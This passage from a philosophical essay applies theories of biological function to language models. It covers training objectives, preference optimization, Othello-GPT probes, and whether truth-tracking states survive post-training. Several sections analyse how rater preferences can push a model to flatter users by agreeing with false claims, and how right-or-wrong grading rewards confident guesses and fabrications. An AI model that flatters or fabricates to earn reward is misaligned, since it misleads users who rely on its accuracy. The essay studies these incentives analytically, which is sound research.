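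Alternatively, the mutation might make feathers worse only for flight but kill the chick by deforming some other tissue. Genes often have several effects. Researchers who wanted to confirm that a mouse gene called Syk was crucial to the development of certain immune cells bred mice without it. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps form blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain Syk because of what it does in the embryo, however useful it is to the immune system.

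Schwartz calls all of this *non-selective maintenance*. The name is a little misleading, because in the last two cases selection does maintain the feathers or the gene, though not for the useful effect in question.

Godfrey-Smith had foreseen this possibility and accepted that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many claims about functions are false. He held that any theory on which functions explain why traits exist has to take that risk. Schwartz replies that the time limit makes the risk far greater, because it would be astonishing if selection had *never* favored feathers for flight, but not if it had failed to do so recently. Griffiths left it to empirical research to find out how common such cases are. Schwartz agrees that only research can do this, but notes that biologists assign functions now, without waiting for the results. A definition of their concept should not make them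 rely on assumptions they cannot check.

One possible defense, which Schwartz credits to Millikan and David Magnus, is that biologists ignore non-selective maintenance when they talk about functions. Schwartz knows of no evidence for this, and biologists have openly debated whether such maintenance occurs, for instance when discussing why some animals help raise young that are not their own.

I would not follow the objection all the way.

 

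Schwartz claims that, under the modern-history requirement, biologists could almost never be confident that hearts are for pumping blood. But some people inherit conditions that weaken the heart's pumping and die young of them, which is the kind of variation that selection needs. The objection is stronger for traits like feathers, where it is harder to find out why particular individuals died. Missing variation is also less of a problem for Griffiths than for Godfrey-Smith. Griffiths counts selection that would have occurred at the expected mutation rate, and if canalization normally keeps variants rare, the evolutionarily significant period becomes longer. Neither point helps with the chick that dies of cold, because in that case the variant did arise, and selection acted on warmth.

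### The continuing usefulness account

Schwartz's alternative splits the modern-history requirement in two. On the *continuing usefulness account*, a trait has the function F if it meets both of these conditions:

- At some time, perhaps long ago, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F contributed to fitness.
- Recently, the trait has made an important contribution to survival and reproduction by doing F.

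So selection can be ancient as long as the usefulness is recent. In a later paper, *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function*, Schwartz argues that modern-history theories conflated the two requirements.

Flight feathers meet both conditions. Biologists may not know what has recently killed birds with poor feathers, but a feather is strong and very light, and its hooks join the parts into a surface that can hold a bird in the air. This structure would be hard to explain if selection had never favored any of it for flight, and flying still helps most birds survive. Keeping warm is also a function of feathers if selection ever favored them for warmth, whether or not that happened before selection for flight.

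Vestigial traits fail the second condition. Selection favored eyes in the naked mole rat's ancestors because they provided sight, but the mole rat's eyes have not done so recently, so seeing is no longer their function.

A trait that gains a new use keeps its old function only if it still serves the old use. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, mention the small bones of the mammalian ear, which were once part of the jaw. These bones no longer help an animal bite, so they have lost that function. They have gained the function of hearing because selection has favored them for it and they still serve it. A feather that came to be used for flight but still keeps its owner warm has both functions. A new use is not enough without selection for it, so holding up glasses is still not a function of noses.

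The account has an odd consequence for uses that lapse and return. Suppose the cave fish whose eyes stayed intact by luck return to the sunlit lake. Once seeing has been useful to them for a while, it is a function of their eyes again, because the ancient selection still satisfies the first condition. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, seeing would become a function again only after new selection favored the eyes for it.

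Schwartz does not define "recently" or "importantly". Millikan and Godfrey-Smith have questioned whether we can tell that a trait contributes to fitness when selection is not currently maintaining it. Schwartz answers that this is an ordinary causal question, because we can find out how feathers keep a bird in the air, and how flying keeps it alive, without finding a rival population with worse feathers.

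The account also presupposes a way of dividing an animal into parts, and this problem is harder to solve. When a structure evolves, it may be unclear whether selection modified an old part, giving it a new function, or added a new part beside it, which alone has the new function. Schwartz expects few such cases in anatomy, but this may not hold for artificial networks, whose parts have no obvious boundaries.

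The philosopher Buller prefers a "weak" historical theory, which relaxes the role of selection further. On this theory, a trait has a function if it contributed to the fitness of ancestors and so to its own reproduction, even if it never competed with an alternative or varied at all.

### Things that persist without reproducing

Hearts and feathers are copied from one generation to the next. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, do not reproduce, but some last longer than others. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore extends the theory so that a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it either reproduce more than its rivals or outlast them. Garson calls the outlasting *differential retention* and requires either process to take place "within a population".

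Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, within a few months most cells in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye, even after the cover comes off. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps cells that respond to both. The researchers inferred that synapses serving the two eyes compete, and that active synapses drive out inactive ones. On Garson's theory, a synapse that survives this competition acquires the function of doing whatever allowed it to survive, which in this case is carrying visual information.

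The argument for the extension is that people accept the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. Differential retention does all of this equally well, so restricting the theory to things that reproduce is unjustified. Millikan could reach a similar result by derivation, though Garson finds this needlessly roundabout. Natural selection presumably gave the brain its general ability to select synapses, and each surviving synapse could derive a function from that ability.

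On this view, some lasting changes in the brain do not create new functions. When one neuron repeatedly activates another, the link between them can grow stronger without any competition. Garson holds that this strengthening may amplify an existing function but cannot create a new one, because nothing has been selected over anything else.

The phrase "within a population" is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson argues that the rocks are not a population, because members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, and one rock's erosion does not affect the next rock's. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, not only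 its neighbors, but critics replied with rocks colliding in a landslide or tumbling in a polishing machine.

In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson concedes that one of these criticisms calls for a substantive revision of the theory, but he keeps the requirement that members of a population interact. Whether things affect each other's survival is a fact about the world, while a group such as "the wolves of Idaho" depends on where someone draws a line. The difficulty arises with copying as well as retention. Critics of the traditional theory had already imagined a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, even though smoothness is not a function of ball bearings.

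If several kinds of selection can create functions, one trait can have conflicting functions. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of directing an animal toward food and sex, while learning gives it the function of directing the animal toward cocaine instead. Some philosophers see this as a problem for the theory. Garson accepts that functions can conflict, and points out that natural selection alone can produce such conflicts. In water striders, for example, selection among individuals favors sexual aggression, while selection among groups works against it.

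Griffiths describes a case where the conflict depends on a mistake. Pigeon breeders choose birds with long tails because they wrongly believe that these birds fly faster. If the tail is treated as a product of the breeders' design, its function is to make the pigeon fast. But a biological trait can only have a function that it has actually performed, so the tail's biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful.

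Two functions can therefore coexist even if they conflict. Whether the old one survives depends on the rule for how recent selection must be. The table applies each rule to a trait that selection favored for effect A long ago and has favored for effect B lately. A network state is in the same position if pretraining favored it for one effect and later training favored it for another.

| Rule | Is A still a function? | Is B a function? |
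|---|---|---|
| Millikan, and Neander's definition as worded | Yes | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith (1994) | Only if recent selection has favored A too | Yes |
| Griffiths | Only if selection favored A within the last evolutionarily significant period, or would have at the expected mutation rate | Yes |
| Schwartz | Yes, if A has recently made an important contribution | Yes, if B has too |
| Garson | Yes as worded, but not if selection must be recent | Yes, even if the trait only persists and never reproduces |

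## What each training stage rewards

Applying any of these rules to a language model requires knowing which effects each training stage favored. The most exact record of this is the stage's *objective*, the formula whose value improves as training adjusts the weights. None of the usual objectives has a term for truth, so each favors true answers only to the extent that something else, such as a document or a rater's choice, agrees with the truth. In-context adaptation has no objective of its own because it does not change the weights.

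### Predicting text

In pretraining, the model's loss on a passage is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for a token, T is the number of tokens in the passage, xₜ is the token at position t, and x₁ … xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Σ means adding up over all positions, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.8, the loss at that position is 0.22. If it gave that token only 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

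The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", seven documents in ten continue with "Sydney" and three with "Canberra". The best prediction is 0.7 for Sydney and 0.3 for Canberra. So a false answer scores better than the true one in any document that contains it, and scores better on average wherever it is more common. The model can lower its loss further by using other clues in the context, for instance by giving "Canberra" a higher probability in an encyclopedia than in a careless travel blog.

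*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its corpus were true. The proof uses the language model as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model must produce false statements at a rate roughly at least twice the classifier's error rate. Most people's birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text, because text about birthdays is full of dates.

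### Imitating chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

T is now the number of tokens in the answer, and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. A false answer scores better than a true one when the demonstrator wrote the false one, whether by mistake or because the prompt called for fiction. The facts about Australia affect the score only by influencing what the demonstrator wrote. Fine-tuning favors accuracy more than pretraining does only because developers choose the demonstrations more carefully than anyone could choose trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

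### Winning approval

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why imitating people is not enough. Developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but they don't want half of its answers on the subject to present the misconception as true.

In preference optimization, a common assumption about raters' choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

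σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives about 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model estimates r, and training then adjusts the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage. E is an average over prompts and over the answers the model in training gives. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities differ more. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the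 reference model. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. A small β makes high-reward answers much more likely, while a large β leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged.

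A false answer gets a higher reward than a true one whenever raters prefer it. It also becomes more probable than the true one if its reward is higher by more than β log(π₀(true)/π₀(false)), where π₀ is the probability under the reference model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the true answer four times the probability of the false one and β is 1, the false answer's reward must be higher by more than about 1.39.

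Direct preference optimization reaches the same optimum by another route. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of π and π₀, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) cancels out, because both answers respond to the same prompt. This leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

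The average is now over rated pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, compared with the reference model. If a rater preferred a false answer to a true one, training therefore favors the false answer.

Under both methods, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. One rater might give 3 points for a true answer and 4 for one that agrees with the user, while another gives 0 and 1. When the two answers conflict, both raters favor agreement by 1 point, so training has the same optimum with either, even though the first rater cares a great deal about truth. This is a difficulty for Williams's proposal to consider the rater's reason for a choice and not just the choice, because different reasons can have exactly the same effect on training.

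Reward models and automated judges can also give high scores for qualities other than truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if a reward favors length and confidence over accuracy, training pushes the model toward detailed fabrications. It adds that language models used as judges often approve fluent answers that contain subtle errors.

### Passing a check

When a program checks the answers, the reward can be 1 for passing and 0 for failing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that reinforcement learning methods can use such rewards directly, while direct preference optimization needs preference data. If developers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the formula for the optimum is the same as before.

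A false answer scores better than a true one only if the check is faulty, such as when the answer key has an error. But even a perfect check can reward a guess that is probably false over "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong. A training reward that grades answers the same way creates the same incentive. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

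"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and no answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Tracking the facts is just as useful to a model when training rewards guesses, because the best guess is still the answer most likely to be true. But rewarding guesses discourages the model from admitting uncertainty, so it could produce many confident falsehoods even if its internal states track the facts well.

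### When predicting text favors tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can favor states that track the situation behind a text. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a theorem about when it does.

The theorem starts with a list of *world states*, the different ways things could be. Each state makes some continuations of a text more likely than others. An *encoding* assigns a code to each state. If it assigns the same code to two states, it *merges* them, and the model cannot treat them differently. The lowest loss a model can reach with a given encoding is the sum of two parts. The first is unavoidable, because even someone who knew the state could not predict every word. The second is the *excess loss* from merging, which equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between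 the predictions that suit the merged states. This divergence is zero only when those predictions are identical.

The excess loss is therefore zero if and only if the encoding differs between any two states that lead to different next-token probabilities in contexts that occur in training.

Suppose a corpus consists of letters from Poland, half written while Warsaw was the capital and half after the capital moved to Kraków. Each letter begins with clues to its period. After the words "our capital is", 90% of the early letters continue with "Warsaw" and 10% with "Kraków", while in the late letters the proportions are reversed. A model that distinguishes the periods can reach a loss of 0.33 at this point, while one that merges them can reach only 0.69, by giving each city a probability of 0.5. Merging the periods therefore adds about 0.37 to the loss.

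If nobody had heard about the move, the early and late letters would read the same. Merging the two periods would then not worsen the model's predictions, so pretraining would not favor keeping them apart. Dalla Riva counts cultural and informational states as world states, so a model may also need to track people's beliefs to predict the text. Pretraining favors tracking a fact separately from what people believe about it only if the fact affects the text independently of those beliefs. For example, even if most letter writers were wrong about the capital, some might mention the city where parliament had just met.

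Real text comes from a single world, where facts such as Australia's capital hardly ever change, so the theorem applies most naturally to things that vary between documents, such as the country under discussion or the position in a game. In Dalla Riva's main experiments, the world states were the languages of translated books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

The theorem also allows an encoding to make distinctions that are not needed to predict the text. Dalla Riva shows that the simplest encoding with no excess loss makes all the distinctions that are needed and no others. A strong enough penalty on complexity can remove some of these too. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus γ times the complexity of the encoding. Keeping two states apart then lowers the total only if it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. For the two equally common periods, the added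 penalty is 0.69γ. If every prediction were about the capital, the distinction would reduce the loss by 0.37 and survive as long as γ was below 0.53. If only one token in a thousand depended on the capital, γ would have to be below about 0.0005. As γ rises, the encoding first loses the distinctions that reduce the loss least relative to the complexity they add.

These results describe the best possible solutions, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds them. Dalla Riva also defines an encoding by the model's behavior, as the set of world states that lead to different predictions. If a model predicts differently for two world states, something inside it must differ too, but the theorem doesn't identify that internal state or show that its function is to track the fact.

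### Othello-GPT

The Othello model that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite provided early evidence that next-token training can produce such internal states. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the next-token loss to train a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the team left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

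The team then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. The best one was wrong 1.7% of the time about whether a square was empty, black or white, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the team also altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for a single square, then checked whether the predicted moves fit the new board. Against the new board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is the kind of evidence that Williams requires, since it shows that the network uses the match between its states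 and the board to succeed at its task.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. This let them flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a vector to the network's activity at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that these models also learned the layout of the board.

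But the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suspect it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty, although changing the internal board still changes its predictions in those positions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks whose answers depended on the board. The models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the team trained a model to output the board itself, the model often made mistakes but recovered "enough of" the board, in the team's words, to get the set of legal moves right. This resembles Dalla Riva's result on distinctions that bring little gain, though Vafa and colleagues tested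 how models learn new tasks, not what their states do during the original one.

The same team trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

The Othello experiments also don't test cases where facts and beliefs conflict. The transcripts of random games contain no false statements, so a state that tracks the board also summarizes the text very well. The experiments are evidence against the idea that next-token training can produce only statistics about which words occur together, but we can't determine from them whether a model trained on ordinary writing tracks what Australia's capital is or what people say it is.

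### What later training can restore

Some distinctions, such as whether a long program is valid, matter a great deal to users but have little effect on the next token. During pretraining, a preference for simpler representations may remove these distinctions from a language model's internal states. Dalla Riva uses a model with two sets of tasks, one from pretraining and one from post-training, to show how later training could restore them.

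Suppose a share α of the training comes from the later tasks and the rest is still pretraining text. How strongly the mixture separates two world states is then a weighted average:

s = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁

The pretraining text separates the states with strength s₀, and the later tasks separate them with strength s₁. Their average, weighted by each stage's share of training, is s. Suppose a model keeps the states apart exactly when s exceeds 0.05. If s₀ is 0.01 and s₁ is 0.41, pretraining alone isn't enough, but the model separates them once more than 10% of the training comes from the later tasks.

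Dalla Riva tested the idea on small networks trained on Lisp, a programming language with many nested brackets. Each network's score measured how much better it predicted properly nested code than code with scrambled brackets. A network trained on code with all brackets removed scored −0.002, so it could not tell the two apart. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code contained brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did, although nobody had labeled any code as valid. But the experiment used only next-token prediction, so it shows the effect of adding relevant text, not of rewarding approval.

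In Dalla Riva's model, later training can add distinctions but never completely remove the pressure to keep old ones, because Dalla Riva assumes that some pretraining text remains in the mixture, which keeps (1 − α)s₀ above zero. This guarantee doesn't hold for a preference stage that uses no pretraining text, where α = 1. Even in a mixture, an old distinction can become too weak to survive. For example, if s₀ is 0.06 and the later tasks don't separate the states at all, an equal mixture lowers s to 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05. The model therefore gives a reason to expect later training to restore neglected distinctions if it rewards them, but doesn't guarantee that the rest will survive.

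### One state behind two answers

Preference optimization can also reward different answers to the same factual question. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital and then asks the model to name it. The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. Raters prefer agreement, so "Sydney" gets a reward of 1 and "Canberra" gets 0.

With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimum multiplies Sydney's probability by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which gives 1.48. Canberra's stays at 0.8, because exp(0) is 1. Dividing each value by their sum, 2.28, gives Sydney about 0.65 and Canberra 0.35. With β = 1, the penalty for leaving the reference model is larger, and Sydney reaches about 0.40. Sydney becomes the more likely answer when β is below about 0.72.

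Now suppose another user asks the same question neutrally, the reference probabilities are the same, and raters give the true answer a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to about 0.97.

| Situation | β | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, either question | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| User insists on Sydney, raters reward agreement | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| User insists on Sydney, raters reward agreement | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
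| Neutral question, raters reward the truth | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A single internal state could contribute to both answers at β = 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's is 1.39 in the reference model. After preference training, it is 3.39 for the neutral question and −0.61 for the insistent user. If the reference value comes from a state that tracks the actual capital, the trained model could produce both results by leaving that state unchanged and having later parts of the network add 2 when the question is neutral and subtract 2 when the user has named Sydney. The state would then favor Canberra in both conversations, even though the model would usually answer "Sydney" to the insistent user. Dalla Riva's compatible point about the theorem is that a model can preserve every relevant distinction and still give misleading answers.

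If training had changed the state itself instead, the probabilities could be the same, and the objective would favor neither arrangement over the other.

A state that tracks the capital helps the model earn reward as long as the training questions include some neutral ones for which raters reward the true answer. If every user insisted on a city and raters rewarded only agreement, the reward would no longer depend on the actual capital. The state would still help the model stay close to the reference model, which gives Canberra the higher probability. It depends on the theory of function whether this counts as being useful for tracking the truth or only for imitating an earlier model.

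## What the theories of function say about a network trained in stages

Theories of selected-effect functions apply to a language model only if its training is a kind of selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, keeping some variants and eliminating others. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, works on a single set of weights, so it has no other variants to eliminate. Its changes are also not random, because at each update a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

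### Whether gradient descent is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein think the lack of randomness in training does not matter for teleosemantics, because training, like natural selection, gives a system something like a goal and makes it possible to distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of that goal. Arthur (2026) adds in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that breeding is still selection even though breeders influence how the next generation of animals varies.

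But neither point explains how selection can happen without a population. Arthur gives the example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase, but only about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. Arthur calls this second process *cumulative selection*, and it happens with a single lock that nobody copies. It requires that features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it, so that progress can accumulate. A network in training meets all three conditions. Random batches of training data make its weights vary, the weights change quickly when the loss is high and slowly near the optimum, and a small learning rate keeps each step short.

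Arthur includes neural networks mainly to stimulate ideas, but the second condition helps to separate useful weights from those that have no effect on the loss. A useful weight stays at its present value because training would move it away from other values, whereas a weight with no effect would stay at any value.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) gives mathematical support for comparing gradient descent to selection. It analyzes a procedure that makes small random changes to one network's weights and keeps each change with a probability that depends on its effect on the loss. When the changes are very small, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with some noise. The procedure resembles selection, even though it uses a single network. However, it produces inferior variants and rejects them, whereas in gradient descent a computer only calculates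 that they would be inferior. This difference matters more to Godfrey-Smith, who requires actual selection, than to Griffiths, who also counts selection that would have occurred.

Garson's theory requires a population, so the network would have to contain one. Its members must be of the same type and affect one another's chances of lasting by using a common resource, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. The members could be pathways through the network, and the resource could be the error that training has yet to correct. Suppose pathways A and B both raise the network's score for "Canberra", and their contributions should add up to 1. If A contributes nothing, an error of 1 is available to strengthen B, but only 0.1 is left if A already contributes 0.9. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each update, so B may fade while A persists.

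*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in a similar way, with the random starting weights supplying the variation and gradient descent amplifying the patterns that reduce error. Gradient descent changes the pathways, so it does more than sort them. Arthur excludes mere sorting, as when beads fall through finer and finer meshes and only the smallest reach the bottom, but no bead changes. It is harder to say how many members the population has, because pathways in a network overlap.

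Some training stages fit Garson's theory more easily than others. Garson holds that trial-and-error learning creates functions, for instance when an infant learns that a piercing cry is more likely than a quieter one to attract its father. In reinforcement learning, a model can produce several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces the ones that score better. These answers do compete with each other, although they are not internal states.

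Nicholas Shea, whose definition of success Williams adapts, avoids the problem by not requiring a population. In Shea's account, feedback *stabilizes* an outcome if producing it in the past helped make the system disposed to produce it now. The system must also reach the outcome robustly, from different inputs and in different conditions. For example, a child may learn to clap because a parent smiles. Making the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, whatever its evolutionary history. Likewise, a person can learn to press a key for points, and we can explain the habit by the points without explaining why the person wants them.

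A language model seems to meet both requirements. Feedback on its past outputs explains why it tends to produce what it does now, and it can name a capital however the user phrases the question. Shea's account is therefore the easiest of the three to apply. But if the function of the clapping is to get the smile, the function of a model's answers after preference optimization may be to get the rater's approval. And Shea assigns functions to what the whole system does, so knowing them does not immediately settle what any state inside it represents.

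### Five histories for the same state

Suppose pretraining can create functions and gave one state the truth-directed function of tracking capital cities. Whether the state keeps this function depends on what happens to it during post-training. Griffiths, Godfrey-Smith and Schwartz wrote about organisms in the 1990s, so the conclusions below extrapolate from their definitions to language models. For now, "recent" means "during post-training", and "useful" means "helping to lower the loss or raise the reward".

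The easiest case is a state that both stages reinforce for accuracy. Raters who know Australia's capital reward the answer "Canberra", and training strengthens the state because tracking the capital leads to that answer. The state therefore keeps its function under every rule.

A state might also be useful in post-training but already so accurate that training leaves it unchanged. Suppose the loss includes the term ½k(w − 1)², where w is a weight that helps produce the state and k is how much that weight matters. The slope of this term is k(w − 1), which is zero when w is 1 or k is 0, so a weight that stays the same could be either ideal or irrelevant. Moving w to 1.1 would distinguish the two cases, because training would bring the ideal weight back to 1 but leave the irrelevant one at 1.1.

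On Griffiths's theory, a state has a function if selection would have acted had the state varied. Schwartz's theory grants it a function if it is still useful and selection once favored it. Godfrey-Smith requires actual recent selection. Random batches constantly disturb the weights, so training has probably corrected many small departures, and those corrections may count as recent selection. A state that nothing disturbed would not meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement.

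Developers can also freeze a model's weights and train only a small number of added ones. The frozen weights resemble the first kind of non-selective maintenance, in which a useful trait persists because it doesn't vary. Arthur's example of a system without the variation that selection needs is a single fruit fly, whose genes are fixed for life. A frozen state that is still useful keeps its function on Schwartz's theory but not on Godfrey-Smith's. The developers' decision to build on this model could count as recent selection, though they choose a whole model, usually without knowing which states it contains.

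Griffiths's rule is harder to apply to frozen weights because it depends on how much variation we should expect. If we compare them with weights in ordinary training, the state keeps its function because training would have preserved it. If we expect no variation because the weights are frozen, we would never expect a useless state to shrink, so pretraining always counts as recent and even a useless state keeps its function. The first reading seems closer to Griffiths's purpose, which was to classify useless leftovers as vestiges.

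In the fourth case, the reward no longer depends on capitals, and the state survives only because preference optimization penalizes departures from the reference model. As with the chick that dies of cold before its poor feathers can affect its flight, selection maintains the trait for a different effect from the one we had in mind. The penalty favors whatever the reference model would have answered, whether or not it is true. If that model gives one of two cities a probability of 0.8, lowering that probability to 0.5 adds 0.22 to the divergence, whether the city is Canberra or Sydney. The penalty therefore selects for agreement with the reference model, and tracking the capital helps only because that earlier model tracked it.

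On Godfrey-Smith's rule, this state has lost its old function and gained the function of matching the reference model. It has probably lost the old one on Schwartz's rule too. If the reference model had a capital wrong, a more accurate state would match it less well. It is therefore odd to credit the state's usefulness to accuracy, even if the state matches the reference model by tracking capitals. The penalty also applies only to the model's outputs, so training could rebuild the state completely as long as the answers stayed the same.

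Finally, post-training may lead the model to use the state for flattery. If flattery works better when the state is accurate, training still favors the state for tracking capitals, and it keeps its function under every rule. If the model can flatter just as well without the state, the state is in disuse.

| What happened in post-training | Millikan and Neander | Godfrey-Smith | Griffiths | Schwartz |
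|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced for accuracy again | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Used but left unchanged | Kept | Kept only if training corrected small departures | Kept | Kept |
| Used with frozen weights | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Kept only by the penalty | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless pretraining is still recent | Probably lost |
| Recruited to flatter | Kept | Kept if flattery requires accuracy | Kept if flattery requires accuracy | Kept if flattery requires accuracy |

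Garson's definition, as worded, leads to the same conclusions as Millikan's and Neander's. If we add the requirement that selection be recent, which Garson describes as part of the traditional theory, it leads to roughly the same conclusions as Godfrey-Smith's.

### What "recent" means in training

The table treats all of post-training as recent, but one could choose a shorter or longer period. The last update alone is clearly too short a period. One batch of training data may contain no geography and the next may contain a lot, so a state could lose and regain its function many times an hour.

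The last stage is a more natural choice, but developers often overlap stages, repeat them or train several copies of a model in parallel. A developer could also describe two stages as one without changing any training updates, and an internal state's function should not depend on that description.

Griffiths's measure avoids both problems because it depends on how long a useless trait takes to shrink. The closest equivalent to this shrinkage in a network is *weight decay*, which many training recipes include. At each update, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing else acts on a weight, it halves in about 0.69/(ηλ) updates.

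Suppose λ is 0.1 throughout, and the learning rate is 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in post-training. An unused weight then halves in about 23,000 updates of pretraining or 690,000 of post-training. Over 10,000 updates of post-training, it shrinks by only 1%. Such a post-training stage is far too short for an unused state to decay, so pretraining still counts as recent. Griffiths's verdict on the state that only the penalty preserves therefore changes from "lost" to "kept".

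Training on other tasks may also reuse an unused state's neurons and destroy the state much sooner than decay would. The relevant period therefore depends on the state and the training recipe, and researchers would have to measure it. If it is usually long, a short post-training stage will seldom remove a function through disuse alone, and would generally have to change the state itself to remove one.

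### Overwriting, disuse, masking and added functions

If a model that used to answer "Canberra" now answers "Sydney", several different things may have happened to the state that tracked the capital.

Training may have *overwritten* the state, so that it now varies with what raters believe. A biological parallel is the penguin's flipper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example of a limb that evolved for flight but no longer has that function. Under any rule that requires recent selection or recent usefulness, an overwritten state has likewise lost its old function of tracking capitals. Under a rule with no time limit, it still has that function and fails at it whenever the raters are wrong.

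The state may instead have fallen into *disuse*, like an emu's wings. It would still vary with the real capital, but no answer would depend on it, so it would be becoming a vestige.

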